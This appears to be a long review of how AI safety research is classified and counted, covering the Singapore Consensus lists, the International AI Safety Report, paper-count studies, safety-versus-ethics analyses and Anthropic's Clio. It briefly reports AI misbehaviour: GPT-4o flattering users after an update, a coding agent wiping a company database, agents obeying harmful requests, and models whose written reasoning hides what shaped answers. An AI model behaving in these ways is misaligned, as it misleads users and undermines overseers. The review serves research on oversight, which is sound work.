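A lack of data could also produce the same counts as either explanation. University researchers have no product to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers matched the eight risk areas. They may avoid studying real use because they cannot get the records, or because a benchmark is quicker to publish. Companies have the records, but a count of published papers cannot distinguish research they keep private from research they never did. Time may also matter, because it is hard to measure the effects of a product that millions of people have used for only two or three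 years.

Some details fit one explanation better than the other, though none is decisive. Companies publish proportionally more than universities on hallucinations and other errors, which make a product less useful to paying customers, as we would expect if commercial incentives shaped their research. But the same incentives should steer companies away from copyright and persuasion, and they publish about as large a share on those topics as universities do. If fear of autonomous systems shaped their research, companies should have published plenty on the safety of agents, but Strauss and colleagues found hardly any. Some of that work may be classified under alignment, which includes deception and power-seeking.

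Comparing companies would be a better test. If concern about existential risk drives the choice of subjects, Anthropic and OpenAI should differ from Microsoft and Meta, where that concern has been less prominent. If commercial pressure drives the choice, each company's research should change after it launches a major product. Strauss and colleagues' dataset is too small for these comparisons, since three of the five companies have fewer than 65 papers each after adjustment. Records of how companies assign staff and decide what to publish would help more, but outsiders rarely see them.

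### The best case for the commercial explanation

The strongest argument for Strauss and colleagues' reading is that companies have the data to study harms from use. They hold the prompts, outputs and error records of their own systems, which is why the study recommends giving outsiders access to these records. Some of these harms had also reached the courts by the time the study appeared. Families were suing Character.ai, whose chatbots play characters, over claims that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of infringing copyright. If companies with the best evidence publish so little about such visible problems, their incentives are an obvious possible explanation.

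The AI Disclosures Project found an example within days of the working paper's release. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it agreed with almost anything they said. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to favourable results from A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different groups of users. OpenAI later admitted, "We also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy."

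The project took this to mean that OpenAI had not thought it necessary to monitor such behaviour after release. But the words fit at least as well with the company having lacked a pre-deployment test, since OpenAI went on to say that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the "deployment process", which could easily mean the checks it makes before a launch. The episode also shows that OpenAI had relevant research under way and did not use it when deciding whether to release the update, a failure that counting papers would not reveal.

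Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought that OpenAI had made an honest technical mistake. He believed the company's culture favours giving users useful answers over keeping them hooked, even at some cost to its business. The project answered that competition for market share still explains why OpenAI released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results. The two accounts are compatible, because engineers can make an honest mistake under pressure to release on time. The project's account requires only that OpenAI gave a favourable A/B test more weight than the doubts of experienced testers, not that anyone there wanted a flattering chatbot.

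## Sorting research by stage of work: the Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026

Only two of Strauss and colleagues' eight categories refer to a stage of an AI system's life. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts all its research topics by stage of work: assessing risks, developing systems, and controlling them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) revises the list and adds a fourth area, societal resilience. Both editions include much research on systems in use, but they spread it over several areas and do not measure how much of it researchers do.

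### From draft to consensus

An eight-member planning committee, which included Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft for consultation. They drew on the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, and on earlier research agendas from companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), government bodies in Britain and the United States, and research groups, including those led by Hendrycks, Ji, Slattery and Weidinger. The list therefore takes much from older taxonomies, so its agreement with them is not independent support for either.

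The committee sent the draft to everyone attending the April 2025 conference in Singapore and revised it several times in response to spoken and written comments. Participants included academics, members of government safety institutes, and staff from Meta, Microsoft and the three companies above. All took part in a personal capacity. Song and colleagues describe no vote or scoring, so "consensus" here means what the writers judged to be broad agreement.

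The list covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research. For example, software for recording incidents would qualify, but a study of whether a reporting law works would not. This distinction is hard to maintain. The control area includes research on how institutions and norms can adapt to AI, and on whether companies' risk-management frameworks are effective, and both could be considered policy research.

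### Assessment, development and control

| Area | Main question | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | How likely and how severe is a harm? | Audits and benchmarks; impacts and forecasting; secure infrastructure for evaluators; system safety; measurement science; dangerous capabilities; loss of control |
| 2. Development | How can developers build a system that behaves as people want? | Specification and validation; design and implementation; verification |
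| 3. Control | How can people watch a system and step in when necessary? | System monitoring; ecosystem monitoring; societal resilience |

Risk assessment includes more than testing models. System safety research also examines the organisation, for instance whether staff who discover worrying behaviour can get senior managers to act on it. Secure infrastructure research aims to let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights, and ideally without the developer learning which tests they ran.

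Development follows the order of traditional safety engineering. Specification defines what a system should do, validation checks that this is what people need, and verification checks that the finished system does it. Suppose a developer specifies that users should approve of a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to flatter them. It would pass verification, because users do approve, but fail validation. This sequence overlaps with the older division into specification, robustness and assurance, but covers more fully how developers choose data and train models.

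Control research works at three levels. At the level of a single system, a provider can watch users, inputs, outputs and the model's reasoning, and intervene with an off-switch or a human decision. Watching users is harder than searching for suspicious conversations, because an attacker can divide a task among several accounts and a researcher testing the safeguards may look like an attacker. Switching off a system that is driving a car can be dangerous, so something else has to take over first.

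Ecosystem monitoring follows AI beyond one provider's product. It covers patterns of use, logs of what autonomous agents do, and provenance, which means tracing where a model or a piece of content came from. For example, developers can mark generated images with a hidden watermark. People can remove watermarks, but Song and colleagues compare them to fingerprints, which help investigators even though criminals can avoid leaving them. Societal resilience, the broadest level, concerns how institutions withstand and recover from harm that nobody prevented.

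### Systems in use appear in all three areas

Some post-deployment research falls outside control, so the three areas do not match the division between pre-deployment and post-deployment work. Under risk assessment, Song and colleagues call for field tests of AI's current effects on work, education, mental health and other parts of life. They suggest starting with small, controlled tests and widening them gradually, as in drug trials. They also want forecasters to study usage data and revise their forecasts as it comes in.

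Song and colleagues cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use AI in different occupations, both as a field test under risk assessment and as usage monitoring under control. Both descriptions are accurate, but a classification that allowed one label per study could include only one of them. If only control papers counted as research on deployed systems, the label would determine whether the Index counted.

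Some research is also misplaced in the opposite direction. Control includes theoretical work on corrigibility, the property of letting an authorised person change an agent's goals or shut it down. Researchers can study this before any such agent exists. Development includes field tests of how several AI agents behave together, because their failures are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Song and colleagues also give two starting points for control. When they introduce the three areas, control begins after deployment, but in their glossary it begins after a system has been created. Research on monitoring a model in internal use is therefore control research under the glossary definition, but under the first definition only if internal use counts as deployment.

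### One filter, two areas

Song and colleagues use the biological weapons filter to show how development and control overlap. The filter counts as control if the system is defined as the language model alone, and as development if the system is defined to include the filter.

The caption that contains this example labels development as Area 1 and control as Area 2, but the main text and an earlier part of the same caption label them as Areas 2 and 3. The main text's numbering fits the example better, because the caption introduces the filter as an overlap between Areas 2 and 3, and blocking a question does not assess a risk, which is the subject of Area 1. The other numbers may come from an earlier draft that listed development first and control second.

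Even with the numbers corrected, it is unclear whether research on filters belongs under development or control. In their glossary, Song and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters. This would put filters under development. But in discussing control, they describe a company that uses a classifier, which is also a filter, to screen a chatbot's answers before users see them. The 2026 edition keeps both passages, so two people could classify the same paper on filters differently and each find support in the text.

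Safeguards might be better classified by whether they are inside or outside the model's weights. This distinction does not depend on how anyone defines the system, and it affects how easily someone can remove a safeguard. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an external filter, but has to alter the model itself to undo a safeguard built in by training.

### What the 2026 edition moved and added

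More than 100 participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. Bengio and colleagues kept most of the glossary and the restriction to technical research. They made societal resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Several topics moved as a result.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
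|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns and provenance | Control | Societal resilience |
| Monitoring individual users | Control | Societal resilience |
| Incident response | Control | Societal resilience |
| Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer | Development | Control |
| Use of models inside the companies that build them | No separate entry | Societal resilience |
| Safer open-weight models and safer agents | No separate entries | Development |

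The research in the row on written reasoning moved from development in the 2025 edition to control in the 2026 edition, although both editions describe it in nearly the same words. Researchers ask a model to explain its answer step by step, then check whether the explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint that the correct option is always "B". Someone who labelled the same papers with both lists would find more control research on this topic with the 2026 list.

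In 2025, user monitoring was meant to find malicious users. The 2026 edition adds vulnerable users, whom a system might harm psychologically. It cites a study of public posts about ChatGPT that found a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before journalists reported it. Researchers can therefore get some warnings from real use without a company's records. The study appears under risk assessment and user monitoring under societal resilience, so research on the same harm is still in two places.

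The main list no longer has entries on off-switches or on handing decisions back to a person, although a companion report on agents includes "interruptibility" and "human oversight" among its principles.

#### Agents

Agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, receive much more attention than in 2025. One reason is that a model acting as an agent will often carry out harmful requests that it would refuse as a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to examine the agent's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues recommend confining agents to restricted environments to limit the damage from mistakes, such as when an AI coding agent wiped out a software company's database in July 2025.

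Other research concerns the infrastructure around agents. Identity credentials could show which agent is acting and for whom. But some popular agents do not follow existing rules, such as the "robots.txt" files in which website owners ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Most monitoring tools work inside a single system, which makes it hard to see how agents from different companies affect one another.

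The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents and groups them by stage:

- Design and development: least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity and auditability.
- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- Operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

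This grouping is closer to a life cycle than the four areas of the main list are. It sorts measures by when somebody should put them in place, which may be long before anyone uses them. For example, auditability is a design principle because developers have to build in a way to keep records, but investigators need those records once the agent is running.

#### Internal use and societal resilience

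Bengio and colleagues write that companies now use models internally to develop new models and to check the safety of other models, and that this may make it harder for developers to understand their own oversight. They call for ways to measure how much AI research has been automated, and for secure systems to keep outside authorities informed about internal uses above a regulatory threshold.

This research belongs to societal resilience in their scheme, even though the models may not have been released. The same area includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which does not require studying an AI system. Societal resilience is therefore not a simple post-deployment category, and neither was control in 2025.

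#### A second way into the list

The most useful addition for a funder may be an index that sorts the priorities by policy problem. Its seven headings are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Each heading points to the relevant parts of the main list.

The entry on mental health and consumer protection points to three of the four areas. Its priorities include specifications that discourage sycophancy (development), broad tests before release and gradual trials with real users (risk assessment), and monitoring for vulnerable people and reporting incidents (societal resilience). The index works like a multi-label classification because it links one harm to several stages at which researchers can work on it. Without the index, a reader would have to gather this work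 from under separate stage headings.

### The International AI Safety Report's arrangement

The three areas of 2025 closely follow the first *International AI Safety Report*. Song and colleagues pair each area with a section of that report, on assessing risks, training more trustworthy models, and monitoring and intervention. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) arranged the material differently. They separate risks from risk management and sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The chapter on managing them has five sections:

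- Technical and institutional challenges
- Risk management practices
- Technical safeguards and monitoring
- Open-weight models
- Societal resilience

The February report puts safeguards and monitoring in one section, whereas the Singapore list divides them between development and control. The report's section on practices is its longest, at 15 pages, which reflects its purpose of assessing what people know about managing risks. The Singapore list instead recommends what to research next.

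The February report gave resilience its own section, five months before the Singapore list made it a separate area. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists resilience measures including strengthening critical infrastructure, detecting AI-generated content and preparing institutions for new threats. The February report and the Singapore list both treat resilience as a main category, but the expert groups behind them overlapped. Bengio chaired the February report and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Kwan Yee Ng worked on both documents.

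The February report is also narrower than the 2025 report. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, all of which the earlier report covered. The omission does not imply that these subjects matter less, because the February report was meant to complement broader assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

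### Priorities are not measurements

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus counts the papers, researchers or money devoted to safety. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400 per cent in a year and argue that investment in capabilities outpaces safety work, but give no comparable figure for safety research. The lists therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim that research concentrates on systems before release, since a long section on monitoring does not show that many people study it.

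A heading can mark a lack of research. Internal deployment has its own entry in the 2026 Consensus partly because researchers still lack basic measures of it. Someone who estimated research effort by counting headings would mistake the new entry for a sign of growth, when it was added to encourage more research.

The editions contain a few remarks about neglected research. In 2025, Song and colleagues called research on model organisms underrepresented, citing the count by Delaney and colleagues. The 2026 edition has no section on model organisms. Bengio and colleagues make a remark more relevant to systems in use, describing the assessment of AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". They cite two papers from 2023, including Weidinger and colleagues' proposal for sociotechnical evaluation. The remark shows that the claim of neglect is still respectable among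 experts, but Bengio and colleagues give no new count to support it.

The lists also do not rank their topics. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about which objectives should come first. A funder who can afford only one project could use the lists to find candidates, but would need other evidence to choose between user monitoring and tamper-resistant models.

Some priorities may not need much new research. On child sexual abuse material and sexualised deepfakes, Bengio and colleagues consider the science fairly mature and see getting existing safeguards adopted as the main obstacle. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This complicates the argument that a shortage of post-deployment papers explains the harm AI systems cause in use. If a company already knows how to prevent a harm but has too little reason to do so, a legal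 duty may have more effect than another paper.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to both editions, which cover user monitoring, usage data and incident response. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the shortage, that company researchers don't regard work on deployed systems as safety research. But the contributors spoke for themselves, and listing a topic did not commit their employers to fund it or publish the results.

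## Maps and counts of the whole field, 2025 and 2026

While the Singapore lists set priorities, other researchers in 2025 and 2026 tried to describe the whole field, either by mapping its topics or by using language models to classify tens of thousands of conference papers. They disagreed about whether safety includes AI ethics, which covers subjects such as bias, fairness and privacy. Counts of post-deployment research depend heavily on whether ethics is included.

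### A map of research agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, is the third in a yearly series. It sorts work by agenda, which it defines as a set of papers and organisations with similar methods, aims or people. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's research on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular steps. Others have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", in which developers nudge a model towards better behaviour by training on its outputs.

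*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes how the team gathered material for the year to 30 November 2025. They searched arXiv for papers with terms such as "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, and added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, and links from other people's reading lists. This gave them about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted these but kept missing relevant work, so the team loosened the filter and sorted the remaining links by hand. They also asked a model to revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results were poor. The finished review has about 800 links (the same page also gives 700) under roughly 70 agendas.

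Ten colleagues read the 80-page draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew best. The review is "shallow" because the team were not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each.

Entries list critics, funders and sometimes the number of people working on the agenda. The team also labelled many agendas by general approach and by how bad a situation they are meant for. Control, for example, is labelled "worst-case" because it assumes that a model is actively trying to get around its safeguards. No label records which stage of a system's life the work applies to. A paper can appear under several agendas. This avoids the distortions of single-label classification, but it means that the agenda totals cannot be added up into shares of the field.

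Arb Research's review defines AI safety as technical work to prevent "future cognitive systems" from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It therefore leaves out misuse, policy, societal resilience and most work on products, though it lists company teams that deal with systems in use, such as Anthropic's Trust and Safety team and the Google DeepMind team whose work includes banning accounts. Someone who read only the review's agendas would conclude that hardly anyone studies how people use current systems.

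According to the review, OpenAI's system cards, at about 60 pages each, now contain much of the company's public safety work. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their earlier paper count. The review also estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment and 10 to 50 on unlearning, but it lists 18 outputs for each, so counting papers would make the two efforts look equal.

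The number of links in the review is also a poor measure of the field's growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the team estimated that the field grew by around 20 per cent a year and said they had also searched harder.

### A map of technical topics

A postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI posted a simpler taxonomy on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. It sorts technical safety research into seven main groups with 27 topics:

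- teaching systems human values and supervising them
- attacks, privacy and the theft of models
- changing conditions, uncertainty and safe learning
- interpretability and the editing of models
- formal proofs and theory
- testing, monitoring and containment
- data, fine-tuning and watermarks

The five topics in the sixth group are benchmarks, red-teaming, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy), containment and runtime monitoring. Runtime monitoring covers watching a model's written reasoning, tool use and outputs. The group therefore includes both tests before release and checks during use.

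An eighth group contains fairness, interface design, collaboration between people and AI, and effects on society. The author covered these only briefly because researchers associate them less with "safety", but said they were definitely relevant to it. Much of the research involving users would go here, and no topic is specifically about usage records or incident reports. The author called the scheme, which has no paper counts, a rough attempt that was probably biased towards familiar areas.

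### Every paper at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers by topic across all 55,794 accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A DeepSeek language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (including explanations of a model's decisions), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. "AI safety" here means research on frontier models, the most capable ones, and on misalignment.

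The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place in 2026, but this probably makes little difference because the three conferences have similar safety shares. Most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 that the compilers could retrieve for 2026. Some of the newcomers may have been doing similar work earlier but describing it differently.

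The compilers revised their instructions to the model several times and published its reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions. But they give no error rate, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between safety, reliability and fairness are fuzzy. CSET's *How we define AI safety tools* describes a more careful procedure. Staff labelled articles by hand over several rounds, built a classifier from those labels and kept some records for validation.

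Each safety paper also went into one of 17 subdomains. The largest are interpretability, with 657 papers (28 per cent), and alignment training, with 457 (20 per cent). Monitoring has 53 (2.3 per cent) and safeguards have 199 (8.5 per cent). No subdomain covers real-world use, so the count doesn't measure how much research deals with it. The monitoring figure is a poor substitute, because a monitoring paper may use only laboratory data and a red-teaming paper might use attacks collected from real users.

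Conference papers are also only part of the field. The count includes 34 papers from eight years on scheming and deception (models that hide what they are doing). The website version of the Arb review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 13 papers on tests for deception and seven on tests for scheming from about one year, although some may appear in both lists. Preprints, reports and forum posts probably explain much of the difference.

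### Safety and ethics papers compared

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three small ones cover ethics and society. To test whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, Silva and Oduro measured which methods, evidence and harms appear in safety papers and in ethics papers.

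The four classes are almost the same as those in the three-conference count. Ethics covers research on the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Reliability covers robustness and explanation for narrower models. Among common borderline cases, social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Privacy-preserving training also counts as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a large language model count as safety.

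One language model screened all the abstracts and kept doubtful cases. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, the first year they outnumbered ethics papers (6.0 per cent).

Silva and Oduro checked these labels more thoroughly than the compilers of the three-conference count checked theirs. They had a model from a different family relabel samples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two classifiers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first screening, but only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper. One of the two authors then judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's labels in 96. Nobody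 checked the cases in which the models agreed, although both could have been wrong.

The two groups of papers used very different evidence. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
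| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The row on deployed systems measures post-deployment research more closely than anything in the other counts, because it records where the evidence comes from. Its 0.8 per cent share is about 17 safety papers in six years. The monitoring subdomain has a similar number, 18, but they are not necessarily the same papers. The true share for deployed systems may be higher, because the models were given only abstracts, and some abstracts do not mention the data.

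The evidence in ethics papers differs less than the ratios suggest. Most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics. Fewer than a fifth use participant data, deployed systems or audits, even if no paper uses more than one of these.

Abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in 11.3 per cent of safety papers and 77.8 per cent of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from the study's definitions. Ethics papers are defined by their attention to harm to people, while mentions of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone did not count as such harm in safety abstracts. The differences between safety topics are more informative. Harm to people came up in 2 per cent of interpretability abstracts, 22 per cent of red-teaming abstracts and 46 per cent of auditing abstracts, although there were only 13 auditing papers.

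Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result partly follows from their rule on social bias, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, however they were classified, and found that three described racial harm in terms of safety. This second result is better evidence for their claim that researchers treat racism as separate from safety, though it cannot show why.

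### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keyword lists to find candidate safety and ethics papers, and had a language model remove those that were mainly about something else. In a test, the keywords alone wrongly matched 41 per cent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 per cent as ethics. The language model did much better, agreeing with each of two human annotators on over 90 per cent of 120 decisions.

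That left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller called a paper purely safety if it matched only safety keywords, purely ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. About 45 per cent were purely safety, about 45 per cent were purely ethics, and fewer than 10 per cent were mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and then built a network connecting authors who had written a paper together. The network included the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

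Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. But 2,328 of the authors in the network, or 51 per cent, were mixed, and their collaborations do not seem to be in that figure. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The within-group share is then 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, without counting mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to safety or ethics.

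The remaining authors still tend to collaborate within their own group. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had chosen partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a group. However, the result covers only the less mixed half of the network, so it does not show that four in five of all collaborations are within a group.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected authors hold the two fields together. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore reflects the whole network, in which a few people write many papers with many others, and is weak evidence about the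 divide between safety and ethics.

The distances between authors suggest a modest divide between safety and ethics. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely than safety–ethics pairs to be that close, at 15.0 per cent. After seven steps, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

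### How bias and fairness change the size of post-deployment research

The table below uses figures from *Whose Safety?* to measure post-deployment research under several definitions of safety. Post-deployment research here means papers with evidence from deployed systems. About 17 of the safety papers and about 203 of the ethics papers have such evidence. The fairness and discrimination group contains 1,778 ethics papers, and the middle row is based on the assumption that they use such evidence as often as ethics papers in general.

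| Papers that count as safety | Total | With evidence from deployed systems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety class only | 2,182 | about 17 | 0.8% |
| Safety plus bias and fairness | 3,960 | about 102 | 2.6% |
| Safety plus all ethics | 6,408 | about 220 | 3.4% |

Including bias and fairness increases the number of post-deployment papers sixfold and more than triples their share. The share remains small under every definition, which supports the view that researchers seldom study systems in use.

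If all 1,778 bias and fairness papers counted as post-deployment research because of their subject, the post-deployment total in the middle row would be 1,795, and its share of the 3,960 papers would rise from 2.6 to 45 per cent. Strauss and colleagues called bias a deployment-stage issue when they reported its decline at companies. The share depends on whether the label describes a paper's evidence or the harm it addresses. Classifying by harm would include a paper that proposes a fairer training algorithm and tests it on an old dataset, although nobody studied a system in use.

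### Reasons for a narrow definition of safety

A narrow definition of safety is more useful to a funder interested in a particular danger. Of the 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27 per cent in their own safety class. They classed another 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning, which included papers that use "safety" in another sense, such as methods that make a learning system behave conservatively. The larger total is therefore a poor measure of how much work deals with misaligned or misused frontier models. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, putting 81 per cent of papers in the same class.

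A broad definition also makes it easier to present ordinary product improvements as safety research. A company would make its models more reliable anyway, so Silva and Oduro put general reliability research in its own class.

Some researchers defend a narrow focus because they consider some harms more severe than others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2023 that AI becoming much smarter than people and replacing them was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. This argument concerns which research deserves priority, not how to classify a paper, because a category can include both severe and minor harms.

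Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical objection, which they call the scoping argument. Ethics researchers often trace harm to institutions and social inequality, and an engineer may not know how to turn a demand for justice into a change in a model's training. The objection has some force for a list of engineering problems, but less for a count of post-deployment research, where the remedy may be to withdraw a product or change how an organisation uses it.

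Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition to criticise it. They took it from company safety frameworks, which set out the risks that require a company to act, because they wanted to know which research counts as safety under the definition that governs those decisions. They also worry that readers will use their findings to argue for absorbing research on race into the safety field on the field's existing terms.

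### Reasons for a broad definition

The company frameworks are also the best practical reason to broaden the definition, because they don't require anyone to stop a release over a harm that falls outside the company's definition of safety. Most have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that consistently disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and requires an ethics committee review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

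Roytburg and Miller also set out the distraction argument, that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI systems already harm. The argument depends on whether safety and ethics research compete. Ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent while safety research grew. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which safety research displaces ethics research. But publication counts do not measure political attention or funding, so the broader complaint may still be right.

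Another reason is that the two fields share problems. Safety researchers study a model's internals to find hidden faults, and ethics researchers want people to understand decisions that affect them, so both have to deal with systems that are hard to explain. Both also need effective ways for people to supervise them.

The separation is hardest to defend when a safety measure causes the unfair treatment. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language and hate speech, as well as alignment training, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The abstracts described this as an ethics problem. But a filter that blocks harmless messages because of the writer's dialect is faulty, and the people who maintain it need to know. A narrow count would leave out the paper that found the fault while including the one that introduced the filter.

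A broad collection with separate totals for safety, ethics and reliability is probably the best choice for measuring post-deployment research, because readers can include or exclude each class. Closer cooperation between the fields would not by itself produce more studies of systems in use. For example, Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that tests whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) and treats different groups fairly. Researchers could run this benchmark entirely in the laboratory.

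## Research on systems in real-world use and access to its data

Silva and Oduro found that fewer than 1% of safety abstracts included evidence from deployed systems. Researchers have used such evidence in several kinds of studies to answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How often people use a system in a certain way | The record stops when the conversation does |
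| User experiments | Whether a design or a task changes how people fare | Studies are short, and participants know they are in one |
| Reports of harm | How a serious failure developed | Nobody can tell from them how common it is |
| Audits of live products | How a product responds to a chosen input | No real user takes part |
| Field studies in workplaces or clinics | What happens to staff, customers or patients | An organisation has to let researchers in |

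Companies can do all of this research. Outsiders can run experiments, collect reports and audit products, but they can study usage records only if companies or users share them.

### What companies learn from their own records

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how Anthropic's tool of the same name analyses conversations, and reports its use on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. A language model first summarises one feature of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details. An algorithm groups similar summaries, and Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information, so analysts see only the descriptions that pass.

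To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio sorted them with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large company can afford this kind of research.

Clio revealed that many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic as part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Tests of single conversations would have missed this abuse because no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in the company's automatic safety filters. The filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

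Clio cannot establish what a user intended or did afterwards, and it will miss a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many accounts. The published results exclude business customers, as Strauss and colleagues complained. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations and restricts the results to authorised staff, so some of the missing research on business use may exist inside the company.

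Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, applied the same approach to 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to use judgement as well as facts, and had a model name the values that each answer expressed. They found 3,307 different values, with "helpfulness" in 23.4 per cent of the conversations. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent, mostly when a request was likely to break the company's rules. Strauss and colleagues cited this study as a sign of misplaced priorities, but some rare, undesirable values in the data pointed to possible jailbreaks, which Huang and colleagues reported to the company's safety teams.

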